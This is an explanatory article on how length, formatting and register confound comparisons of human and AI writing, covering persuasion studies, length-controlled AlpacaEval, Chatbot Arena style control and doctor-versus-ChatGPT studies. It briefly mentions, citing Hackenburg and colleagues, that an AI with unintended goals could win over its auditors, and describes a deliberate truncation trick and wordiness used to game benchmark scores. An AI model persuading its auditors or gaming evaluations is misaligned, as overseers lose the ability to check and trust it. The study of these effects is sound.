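# Comparing Text by People and by AI Models When Length and Style Differ

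## How model and human writing differ, and when the difference misleads

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence often compare texts by people with texts by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model writes in response to an instruction, called a prompt. In a typical study, people and a model receive the same or a similar task, readers or a computer program judge the results, and the researchers report a difference. They might find, for example, that the model's messages changed more opinions or that its answers contained more false statements.

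In studies that compare writing by people and AI models, the models' texts tend to be longer, more formal and more tidily laid out. If they also change more readers' minds, the models may have chosen better arguments, or readers may just have had much more text to read. To keep these explanations separate, it helps to distinguish a text's source from its surface features. The source is the person or AI model that produced the text. The surface features are its length, layout, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone, as distinct from what it says.

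### Decisions that rest on the comparison

Interest in persuasion comes partly from politics and partly from the oversight of AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that campaigns and lobbying firms with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have the stronger case, and that scammers would no longer need human staff to work on each victim. They also raise the possibility that an AI system with goals its makers did not intend could win over its auditors.

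Companies consider the question in their release decisions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as a domain in which a model may reach a "critical capability level". Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first outside release. It considers the model acceptable to deploy if the model reaches none of them, or if Google judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. In related research, Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, randomly assigned people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a baseline without AI. The apparent size of a capability in such a design depends on what the baseline group reads.

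Mistakes in detecting AI writing can harm individuals. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can recognize AI writing from a single document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. Teachers and literary prize juries could use such a tool, but a false alarm could lead them to accuse someone who wrote their own text. In May 2026, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced an accusation of using AI, which did not hold up. An error rate measured on short, casual human texts would be a poor guide to how often a detector wrongly flags people who write long, formal ones.

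Comparisons of honesty help people decide whether a model may answer questions without a person checking, and how far its overseers can rely on its reports about its own work. Length also affects these comparisons, because a longer text usually contains more statements that could be wrong.

### Typical surface differences

The gap in length turns up in very different kinds of writing. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on essay writing, gave people and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the same instructions to write at least 200 words about the four-day workweek, drawing on summaries of four documents. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers by people and by 12 models. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded how much elite competitive debaters and AI systems wrote per reply in live text conversations about policy. *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal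 Ideation* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) compared answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to people in distress with the answers that members of an online support forum had written.

| Kind of text | Words, people | Words, models | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essay | 277 | 496 (median) | *Who Thinks First?* |
| Review of a scientific paper | 155 | 194 to 516 | *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* |
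| Reply in a policy conversation | 54 | 294 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Reply to a distressed forum user | 55 | 235 to 324 | Shimgekar and colleagues |

Models write more than people, but how much more depends heavily on the setting. The models wrote between 1.3 and 3.3 times as much as people in the essays and reviews, and between four and six times as much in the quick exchanges.

Models' texts also resemble one another more than people's do. In *Who Thinks First?* the standard deviation of length, which measures how widely the essays scatter around their average, was 103 words for people and 38 for the model. The researchers also converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar essays lie close together. The model's essays formed a dense cluster of their own, and on average 98% of a model essay's ten nearest neighbours were also by the model. Some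 of this uniformity follows from the design, because a single model wrote all hundred machine essays while a hundred different people wrote the human ones.

A register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a casual chat, a news report or an academic essay. Models lean towards the register of edited, informative prose even where the situation calls for another. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven openly available models with people in five registers. Nearly all the models used longer words, more participial clauses ("leaning on his stick, he…") and more nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") than people did. The model closest to people differed from register to register. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and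 colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT favours nouns over verbs and varies its writing less between registers than people do. On a scale of formality from 0 to 1, Shimgekar and colleagues scored the forum members' replies at 0.57 and GPT-4o's at 0.92 or more.

The tendency persists in more recent models. For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 personal stories. Contractions such as "can't" fell by 31%, average word length rose by 8.5% and commas by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Each of the 13 features van Nuenen measured moved in the same direction for all three models. Van Nuenen compared each story with its own revisions, so differences in topic or original author can't explain the shift. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports about half as many pronouns in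 essays written with language models as in essays people wrote alone, and much less argument from personal experience.

Some of these figures can mislead because text length can affect measurements of other features. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reports that models use a less diverse vocabulary than human reviewers, based on the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words). This ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur, and the models' reviews were longer. Van Nuenen used a measure that depends less on length and found that vocabulary became *more* diverse when models rewrote a story. The tasks differ, so the two results need not conflict. Length also doesn't fully explain the result for the reviews, because Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the shortest reviews, also had the lowest ratio.

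*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models picked out of 110 documents with those that readers picked. At first the models' picks appeared more encyclopedic, with more definitions and capitalized words. But they were also about 20 characters longer, and a longer sentence has more room for both. The difference in register disappeared among sentences that were equally long and equally far into the document.

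### Where the differences come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. They then use instruction tuning to teach it to answer requests, usually based on human preferences. Annotators pick the better of two answers, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their picks, and the developers adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers well.

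Much of the characteristic style of model writing seems to come from instruction tuning. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, had models continue human texts from several genres. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations at 2.1 times. Meta's Llama 3 stayed close to human rates as a base model but moved away from them after instruction tuning. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, likewise found that base models imitated English style best. It is harder to establish which part of the tuning causes the change, because companies do not publish the details.

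Human taste is probably one reason models favor lists and longer answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data of several reward models, the programs that stand in for human judges. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest bias toward length, with chosen answers slightly longer than rejected ones. Training can magnify these preferences. On pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built to differ mainly in one feature, reward models preferred the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1%. However, the two list figures come from different sets of texts, and people also liked lists a good deal on the purpose-built pairs, so the evidence that reward models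 exaggerate human taste is stronger for length than for lists.

Prompts also affect the style and length of a model's writing. Chatbot companies place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo ChatGPT's long default prompt instead of a one-line request, its style was closer to that of newer models such as GPT-4 than to its own style under the short request. In the forum study, guidance about the kind of distress in a post and the traits of a supportive reply lengthened GPT-4o's answers from 235 to 324 words on average. Instructions can also partly reduce the difference from human writing. A request to preserve the author's voice reduced the stylistic shift that van Nuenen measured by about a third.

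A measured gap between "human" and "AI" text reflects the circumstances of the human writers as much as the habits of the model. Participants in *Who Thinks First?* were paid $30 for a session of about an hour, with a suggested 20 minutes for the essay and a minimum of 200 words. They wrote 277 words on average, which is about what one would expect under those conditions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the human debaters took about 95 seconds to produce their 54 words, while the AI systems answered in under a second. Members of a support forum are unpaid and fit their writing around other activities.

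### Confounders and mediators

Whether a difference in a surface feature distorts a comparison depends on how the difference arose. Epidemiologists have standard terms for this, which *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) sets out. A confounder comes before the cause under study and influences both it and the outcome. Age, for instance, raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and death, so a raw comparison of death rates between people with and without the disease partly measures the effect of age. A mediator comes after the cause and passes its effect on to the outcome. For example, social position affects diet, which in turn affects the heart.

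In a comparison of texts, the source is the cause and whatever the readers or graders record is the outcome. Length is often a mediator. In *Who Thinks First?*, both sides had the same topic, reading material and instructions, but their essays were 277 and 496 words long, so the source caused the difference in length. If longer essays persuade more readers, part of the source's effect on persuasion comes through length.

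Differences in topic can mislead even when neither writer caused them. Suppose a researcher has collected human texts mostly about abortion, on which few readers change their minds, and model texts mostly about parking charges. The model will look more persuasive because of its topics. Instructions can confound the comparison in the same way if the researcher asks people to "reply briefly" and the model to "give a thorough answer".

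The choice of human writers can also mislead, though less obviously. Hackenburg and colleagues paid random members of the public £12 an hour and gave them no time to prepare. They paid debaters £30 an hour, including about eight hours of research beforehand, and professional canvassers £140 an hour. If researchers recruit only unprepared members of the public and report a gap between AI and "humans", they mix the effect of the source with the effects of skill, preparation and pay. They avoid this problem if they claim only that AI persuades better than unprepared members of the public.

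The same feature can be either a confounder or a mediator. If a researcher asks a model for 500 words and takes the human texts from a website that cuts posts off at 50, the researcher has set the difference in length. Length is then a confounder, even though the word counts might look just like those from an experiment in which it was a mediator. Schuler and colleagues stress that statistical analysis generally cannot tell the two apart. The researcher has to decide based on how the texts were produced.

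Analysts have to remove confounding, either by giving both sources the same topics and instructions or by adjusting statistically afterwards. How they should treat a mediator depends on which effect they want to measure. The total effect is the difference in outcome between the sources when each writes as it normally would. The controlled direct effect is the difference when the mediator is held at the same chosen value for both. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets*, a paper on comparing the health of immigrants and non-immigrants, states that anyone who wants the total effect should not control for the mediator, because doing so removes the part of the effect that runs through it. When length is a mediator, an analyst who corrects for it out of habit therefore changes the question, perhaps without noticing.

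### An example with four numbers

In a hypothetical experiment, readers rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, read a text in its favour, and rate their agreement again. The invented figures below give the average change in points.

| Source | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 6 | 10 |
| Person | 5 | 8 |

By default, the model writes long texts and people write short ones, so the total effect of the source is 10 − 5 = 5 points. The controlled direct effect is 6 − 5 = 1 point if both write short texts and 10 − 8 = 2 points if both write long ones.

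Anyone judging the risk from deployment needs the 5-point figure. A campaign that uses a model to write its leaflets will not shorten them to make a comparison fair, so its readers will see the long version. Reporting 1 point on the grounds that the rest is "only length" would hide four fifths of the extra influence the campaign gains.

The smaller figures measure ability at equal length. The 1-point figure applies where the medium forces everyone to be brief, as text messages do. It also matters to a platform considering a limit on message length, because the limit would shrink the model's lead from 5 points to 1 and its effect on readers from 10 points to 6. The 2-point figure applies where people have the time and money to write at length, as a well-funded campaign with professional writers might.

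The gap with length removed has no single correct value, because extra length adds 4 points to the model's text and only 3 to the person's. Statisticians call this an interaction. We can split the total as 1 + 4, which attributes 80% of the gap to length, or as 2 + 3, which attributes 60%. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. Under an interaction, the controlled direct effect changes with the level of the mediator (here, length), and subtracting it from the total no longer yields a meaningful "effect of length". Under some other definitions, the parts do add up to the total. The natural direct effect, for example, fixes length at whatever it would have been without the AI, which here means short texts and an answer of 1. But choosing that definition amounts to choosing short texts. A regression that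 adjusts for length, the usual tool in work on automatic judges, would in its simplest form return one figure somewhere between 1 and 2, depending on how many texts of each kind the data contained.

Real studies seldom fill all four cells of the table. The 8 requires long texts by people, and there may be hardly any. Igelström and colleagues call the range in which both groups occur the region of common support, which for texts is the overlap in length between the sources. In *Who Thinks First?* the typical model essay was about two standard deviations longer than the average human one, so a comparison at 500 words would depend on a handful of human writers. They are probably unusual, because someone who writes 500 words when 200 would do may care or know more about the subject, and readers may respond to that. Length and persuasion would then share a cause, so holding length fixed would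 remove a mediator but introduce a confounder. Asking a random half of the writers for long texts avoids this problem.

Researchers who shorten a text for comparison must decide what to cut. An editor can halve a text by removing padding or by removing arguments, and the two versions would not be equally persuasive. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates go wrong because the feature under study changes together with many other features of the text. For example, when Hackenburg and colleagues held AI systems to the length and speed of human replies, the systems' 4.1-point lead over coached debaters fell to zero, but a 50-word reply also has room for fewer facts than a 300-word one.

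## Automatic judges that preferred longer answers

Researchers who can't get new texts can try to correct for length statistically. The standard method comes from leaderboards that rank only AI models, not human writers. Conditions there were favorable because there was a lot of data and an outside ranking to check the results against.

Paying people to compare chatbot answers is slow and expensive, so many developers use a second language model to judge whether a change has improved their chatbot. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) aims to fix one test of this kind, AlpacaEval. In AlpacaEval, the model under test answers 805 instructions typical of what users ask a chatbot, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answers the same instructions as a baseline. GPT-4 Turbo then judges each pair of answers, shown in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's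 answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a win rate of 50% means the tested model is level with the baseline.

AlpacaEval didn't control for length at first, because human raters also leaned toward longer answers. But once it became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores just by making a model wordier. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by adding a sentence to the prompt. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible while still giving all necessary information, its answers won 22.9% of comparisons with its ordinary ones. When they asked for as much detail as possible, its answers won 64.3%. The request for detail raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the ordinary scores of two models it had trailed.

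### How the correction works

The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. This is a controlled direct effect, with the difference in length held at zero. Dubois and colleagues start with a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several influences. Since the baseline never changes, we can write it as:

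P(model's answer wins) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability. Zero gives 50%, positive numbers give more than 50%, and negative numbers give less.

The model term θ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to length. The function tanh climbs steeply near zero and then levels off at 1, which builds in the assumption that extra words matter less and less. In the last term, γ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much this difficulty changes the tested model's chances. Accounting for the large variation between instructions makes the other estimates more precise.

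Dubois and colleagues estimate γ for each instruction from the results of all models together. They then hold those values fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ for one model at a time, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change older scores. They set the length term to zero, calculate the probability for each instruction from the remaining terms, and average the probabilities over all 805 instructions.

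In an invented example, a model is exactly as good as the baseline (θ = 0) on instructions of average difficulty, where the last term is also 0. Its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. Length then contributes tanh(1) = 0.76, so the uncorrected win rate is logistic(0.76) = 68%. With the length term set to zero, the win rate is logistic(0) = 50%, so the whole lead came from length. If the answers were two standard deviations longer, length would contribute 0.96 and the uncorrected win rate would be 72%, only 4 points higher.

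### What the correction achieved

GPT-4 Turbo's scores originally ranged from 22.9% for concise answers to 64.3% for detailed ones. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%, but it worked less well for some other models.

| Model | Win rate, concise to detailed | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
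| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

After the correction, the advantage of detail disappeared for Mixtral, but it only fell from 15 points to 12 for Claude 2.1 and from 14 to 12 for the older GPT-4. These two models may have given better answers when they wrote more, or the correction may have missed part of the judge's bias, and the win rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

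Dubois and colleagues checked AlpacaEval against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Models that wrote briefly gained most. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were over a quarter longer than the baseline's, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%.

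Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. The first, stratification, averages the model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate on those where it wrote less. The second divides the overall win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, ordinary and detailed prompts | Points gained by truncation |
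|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Division by length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Stratification | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Division did nearly as well as regression and better on truncation, but its result no longer behaves like a win rate, because model A's score against B and B's score against A need not add up to 100%.

The last column reports an attempt to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. But in these data short answers always lose and answers of normal length usually win, so a plain regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, which makes the model term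 account for poor results first. This reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one. Stratification does much worse because a handful of good answers can make up half the score.

### The same idea with human raters

People's judgments can need the same correction. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of training a model to summarize Reddit posts. One used human preferences between summaries as the training signal, and the other used another AI model's preferences. Human raters preferred both models' summaries to those of a baseline that had only learned to imitate examples, but the preferred summaries were also longer, averaging 161 and 164 characters against the baseline's 132.

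For each pair of models, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the win rate from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths alone, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. The win rate fell from 71% to 59% for the model trained on AI preferences and from 73% to 61% for the one trained on human preferences, so each lost more than half of its lead over 50%. The same adjustment lowered win rates by only 2 or 3 points in a second task, helpful conversation, so the size of a length effect in one kind of text is a poor guide to its size in another.

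The raters also preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones, 79% and 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues give no length-adjusted figure for this comparison, the only one in the study between human and machine writing.

### Style control on the leaderboards

LMSYS, the research group that created Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar correction in August 2024 and extended it to layout. Chatbot Arena has no fixed baseline, so it uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength and predicts the chance that A beats B as logistic(strength of A − strength of B). LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms inside the logistic function, for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as much larger between answers of 20 and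 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520, whereas AlpacaEval's formula treats both gaps alike.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th in the ranking and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

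These results also limit what we can conclude from the 0.98 correlation. Dubois and colleagues compared their corrected scores with Chatbot Arena's ordinary ranking, before style control existed, and the voters behind that ranking favored long answers themselves. The correction therefore made an automatic judge agree better with people who like length. It removed the part of the judge's preference for length that exceeded the voters' own, but we can't tell from the correlation whether it removed more than that.

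Arena-Hard-Auto is a test with 500 difficult prompts and a model as judge. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) applied style control to both this test and Chatbot Arena, and the two rankings then had a correlation of 98.6%. They also tried to raise the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B by changing its instructions. Without style control, asking for more detail raised the score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, lower than the ordinary version's 41.7.

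Asking for more formatting left the uncorrected score almost unchanged, at 44.9, but with style control the formatted version scored only 34.9. One explanation is that the answers got worse and the formatting made up for it in the uncorrected score. Another is that style control subtracts the average benefit of formatting across all models, even from a model that gained nothing from it.

### What judges reward besides length

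In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues had model judges score Arena-Hard-Auto answers overall and for correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style drove the overall score, because a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also raise its score on every criterion.

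Their second experiment is better evidence because they changed the answers directly. Reversing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%, although the instructions for both rewrites forbade changes to factual claims. These changes differ in size, since a sarcastic rewrite alters every sentence and a reversed fact alters only one. Even so, a judge meant to reward accuracy should penalize a false central claim more heavily than brevity. Correcting for length would not remove the effect of tone.

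Leaderboards have since added more controls. In 2025, *Sentiment Control*, from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), added emoji and emotional tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. On Scale AI's rival leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its competitor won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controls for length, formatting and loading time.

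According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model, without the style correction, by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases in a new kind of vote, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

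### Applying the correction to people and AI models

A study of human and AI writing could use the same regression, with "AI" and "person" in place of two models. The first difficulty would be a lack of overlap in length. On a leaderboard with many models and hundreds of instructions, even a wordy model sometimes writes less than its opponent. The gap in length between people and AI models can be much larger, as it was between the debaters and AI systems in the policy conversations.

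Suppose an AI model beats people 68% of the time and its texts are always longer by about the same amount. The data then determine only the sum of the model term and the length term, which is 0.76. If the model term is 0 and the length term is 0.76, the corrected win rate is 50%. If the model term is 0.76 and the length term is 0, the corrected win rate is 68%. Both fit the data equally well, and so does a model term of −0.5, which would mean that people write better at equal length. Regression software will still print an answer, and if it uses a penalty on the length term, like the one Dubois and colleagues added against truncation, that answer will be close to 68% because of the penalty rather than the evidence.

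When the lengths overlap only a little, the result depends on the shape of the curve relating length to preference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment assumes the regression has learned the true relationship. Their ratio, AlpacaEval's tanh and Arena's proportional difference are three different guesses at this relationship. All three may fit well at the lengths where most of the texts lie, yet give different predictions for a 300-word human reply if the data contain none. Each also uses only the gap or ratio between the two lengths, so none of them distinguishes a pair of short texts from a pair of long ones.

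Another problem, which more data would not solve, is that some good qualities make answers longer. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may be both longer and more often right. The length term then includes part of the benefit of the reasoning, and the correction removes it. Scale AI's control for loading time carries a similar risk. It lowered the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from 2nd place to 7th. But Scale AI also found that thinking versions did better on difficult questions, so some of the waiting time probably went into producing better answers.

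A distortion like the one from the truncation trick can also arise unintentionally. If people who write more also take more care, a regression will attribute their better results to length. It will then predict that people would do very well if they wrote as much as the AI model, even though a hurried writer who has to fill 300 words may only add padding. The regression will therefore understate the model's lead.

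LMSYS wanted randomized trials of length and formatting for reasons like these. When the texts already exist, researchers can at least limit the comparison to lengths that both people and models produced. This avoids extrapolation, but the short human texts may still come from people in a hurry.

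## Doctors' and chatbots' answers to patients

Researchers can restrict a comparison to shared lengths only if people and models wrote some texts of similar length, and in the best-known comparison of medical advice, the doctors and the chatbot hardly did. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 exchanges from October 2022, drawn at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public posts medical questions and volunteers answer them. Moderators check the credentials of the doctors who take part. Ayers and colleagues kept the first answer a doctor gave to each question. In December 2022 they put the same questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and started a fresh session for each one.

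Three health professionals judged each pair of answers. They saw the two in random order, without phrases that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and chose the better one. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for its empathy or bedside manner.

| | Doctors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, of 585 evaluations | 21.4% | 78.6% |
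| Average quality | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Average empathy | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Rated empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Average length in words | 52 | 211 |
| Middle half of the lengths | 17 to 62 | 168 to 245 |

One patient had splashed bleach in an eye and worried about going blind. The doctor replied in about 30 words that it sounded fine, that one should always flush the eye after such an accident, and that Poison Control could help. ChatGPT expressed sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, listed the symptoms that require a doctor, and said blindness was unlikely. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer. Its extra length included both politeness and information the patient could use.

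In another case, a doctor answered a question about a head injury with little more than a list of warning signs. The three evaluators rated the doctor's answer higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all of them preferred ChatGPT's, which scored higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33).

### The check on longer answers

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy. They also repeated the comparison using only the doctors' longer answers. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer 71.4% of the time when the doctor's was longer than the median, and 62.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%) when it was among the longest quarter. The doctors' longer answers also scored higher for quality and empathy, but still below ChatGPT's.

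If the groups were equal in size, these figures imply that ChatGPT won about 86% of the time against the shorter half of the doctors' answers, 81% against the next quarter by length and 62% against the longest quarter. ChatGPT therefore still led when doctors wrote more than one line, but its lead shrank a good deal once they wrote more than a few sentences.

The check can't show whose answers would do better at equal length, because an answer needed only 63 words to count among the doctors' longest quarter, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168. The doctors' longest quarter averaged at most 173 words. Their overall average is 52, so the averages of the four quarters must add up to 208, and the shortest quarter averages at least 1 word and the next two at least 17 each. That limit is an extreme case, and if the three shorter quarters averaged 10, 25 and 45 words, the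 longest would average 128, compared with 211 for ChatGPT.

Because the doctors who wrote the most chose to, we don't know how the others would have done if asked for 200 words. We therefore can't extend the trend to conclude that doctors would draw level at around that length.

### What a forum reply represents

The uncorrected result is the relevant one for a patient deciding between posting on r/AskDocs and asking ChatGPT, because it measures the total effect of the source, including the longer answer the patient would get from ChatGPT. A hospital considering whether to let a chatbot draft messages needs to compare the chatbot's drafts with what its own doctors write to their patients. Forum doctors, by contrast, answer strangers without pay, without the patient's records and without responsibility for what happens next. Ayers and colleagues call the use of forum exchanges their study's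 main limitation.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, had 1,454 American adults rate answers to 65 of the same questions, with each person reading one answer. ChatGPT averaged 3.25 for empathy and the doctors 2.60, a lead of 0.65 points compared with 1.5 in the original study. The difference was a little over half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.56). Ayers's evaluators were also co-authors of the original study, but these outside raters also found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic. However, they read the same texts, with the same gap in length.

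Ruben and colleagues also asked research assistants, who didn't know the source of each answer, to rate 13 features on a scale from 1 to 3. The answers differed most in how hurried they seemed, with scores of 2.42 for the doctors and 1.11 for ChatGPT. Ruben and colleagues think the forum answers are probably not a fair sample of how doctors write in their own practices.

Combining studies doesn't solve this problem. In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) pooled four comparisons and found that models scored 1.02 standard deviations higher on empathy (confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). Pooling reduces random error, but if the models wrote more in most of the studies, the average still includes the effect of length. Richter and colleagues note that the models' answers were generally longer.

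### Different human writers

Four later studies changed the task and the people who wrote the human answers:

- Yong, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, took 19 complaints to a Singapore hospital and compared the replies its staff had written with GPT-4's.
- Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, had two specialists and GPT-4o answer 200 questions about weight-loss surgery, and 189 patients rate the answers.
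- Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, compared six senior British clinicians with a system built on GPT-5.1 that could look up medical guidelines.
- Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, compared GPT-3.5 with a published Chinese guide to inflammatory bowel disease, written mainly by specialists.

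| Study | Length, people | Length, model | Empathy, people | Empathy, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | 52 words | 211 words | 2.15 of 5 | 3.65 of 5 |
| Yong and colleagues | 76 words | 238 words | 4 of 10 (median) | 8 of 10 (median) |
| Vedder and colleagues | 262 characters | 607 characters | 3.2 of 5 | 4.1 of 5 |
| Guo and colleagues | 73 words | 211 words | 3.30 of 5 | 4.37 of 5 |
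| Yan and colleagues | not reported | not reported | 3.99 of 5 | 4.06 of 5 |

Vedder and colleagues asked patients to rate the length of answers on a scale where 1 meant far too short, 3 ideal and 5 far too long. The specialists' answers averaged 2.4 and the model's 3.4. Patients found the model slightly wordy, but they also felt that the specialists had told them too little. They rated the specialists' answers much less complete than the model's (3.4 against 4.5) and almost as clear (4.6 against 4.8). The model's answers were preferred by 64.9% of patients and the specialists' by 18.5%. Correcting for length would therefore remove some of what patients valued.

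The specialists' answers grew from 162 characters on easy questions to 345 on hard ones. Their empathy scores rose from 3.0 to 3.3, while the model's stayed at about 4.1. This suggests that extra length raises doctors' empathy scores a little, though the doctors may also have taken more care over hard questions, spending 126 seconds on each on average, compared with 54 on easy ones.

Conditions most favored the human answers in the comparison between ChatGPT and a guide to bowel disease, which drew on seven years of contact with patients and was in its ninth printing. Three doctors and three patients made 1,578 evaluations and preferred ChatGPT in 48.4% of them, which is not significantly different from an even split. They rated overall quality 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the book. They also rated ChatGPT more complete (4.21 against 3.88). ChatGPT averaged 0.07 points higher on empathy,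 but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper's text describes ChatGPT as "inferior" on empathy despite its higher average. The book did significantly better than ChatGPT on 20 questions that patients had helped to answer.

Ayers and colleagues also used a version of GPT-3.5, so a weaker model is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT's lead nearly disappeared. The people who wrote the books' answers had time, editors and a reason to write well. However, the language, the subject and the evaluators differed too, and without word counts we can't say whether the books' answers were also closer to ChatGPT's in length.

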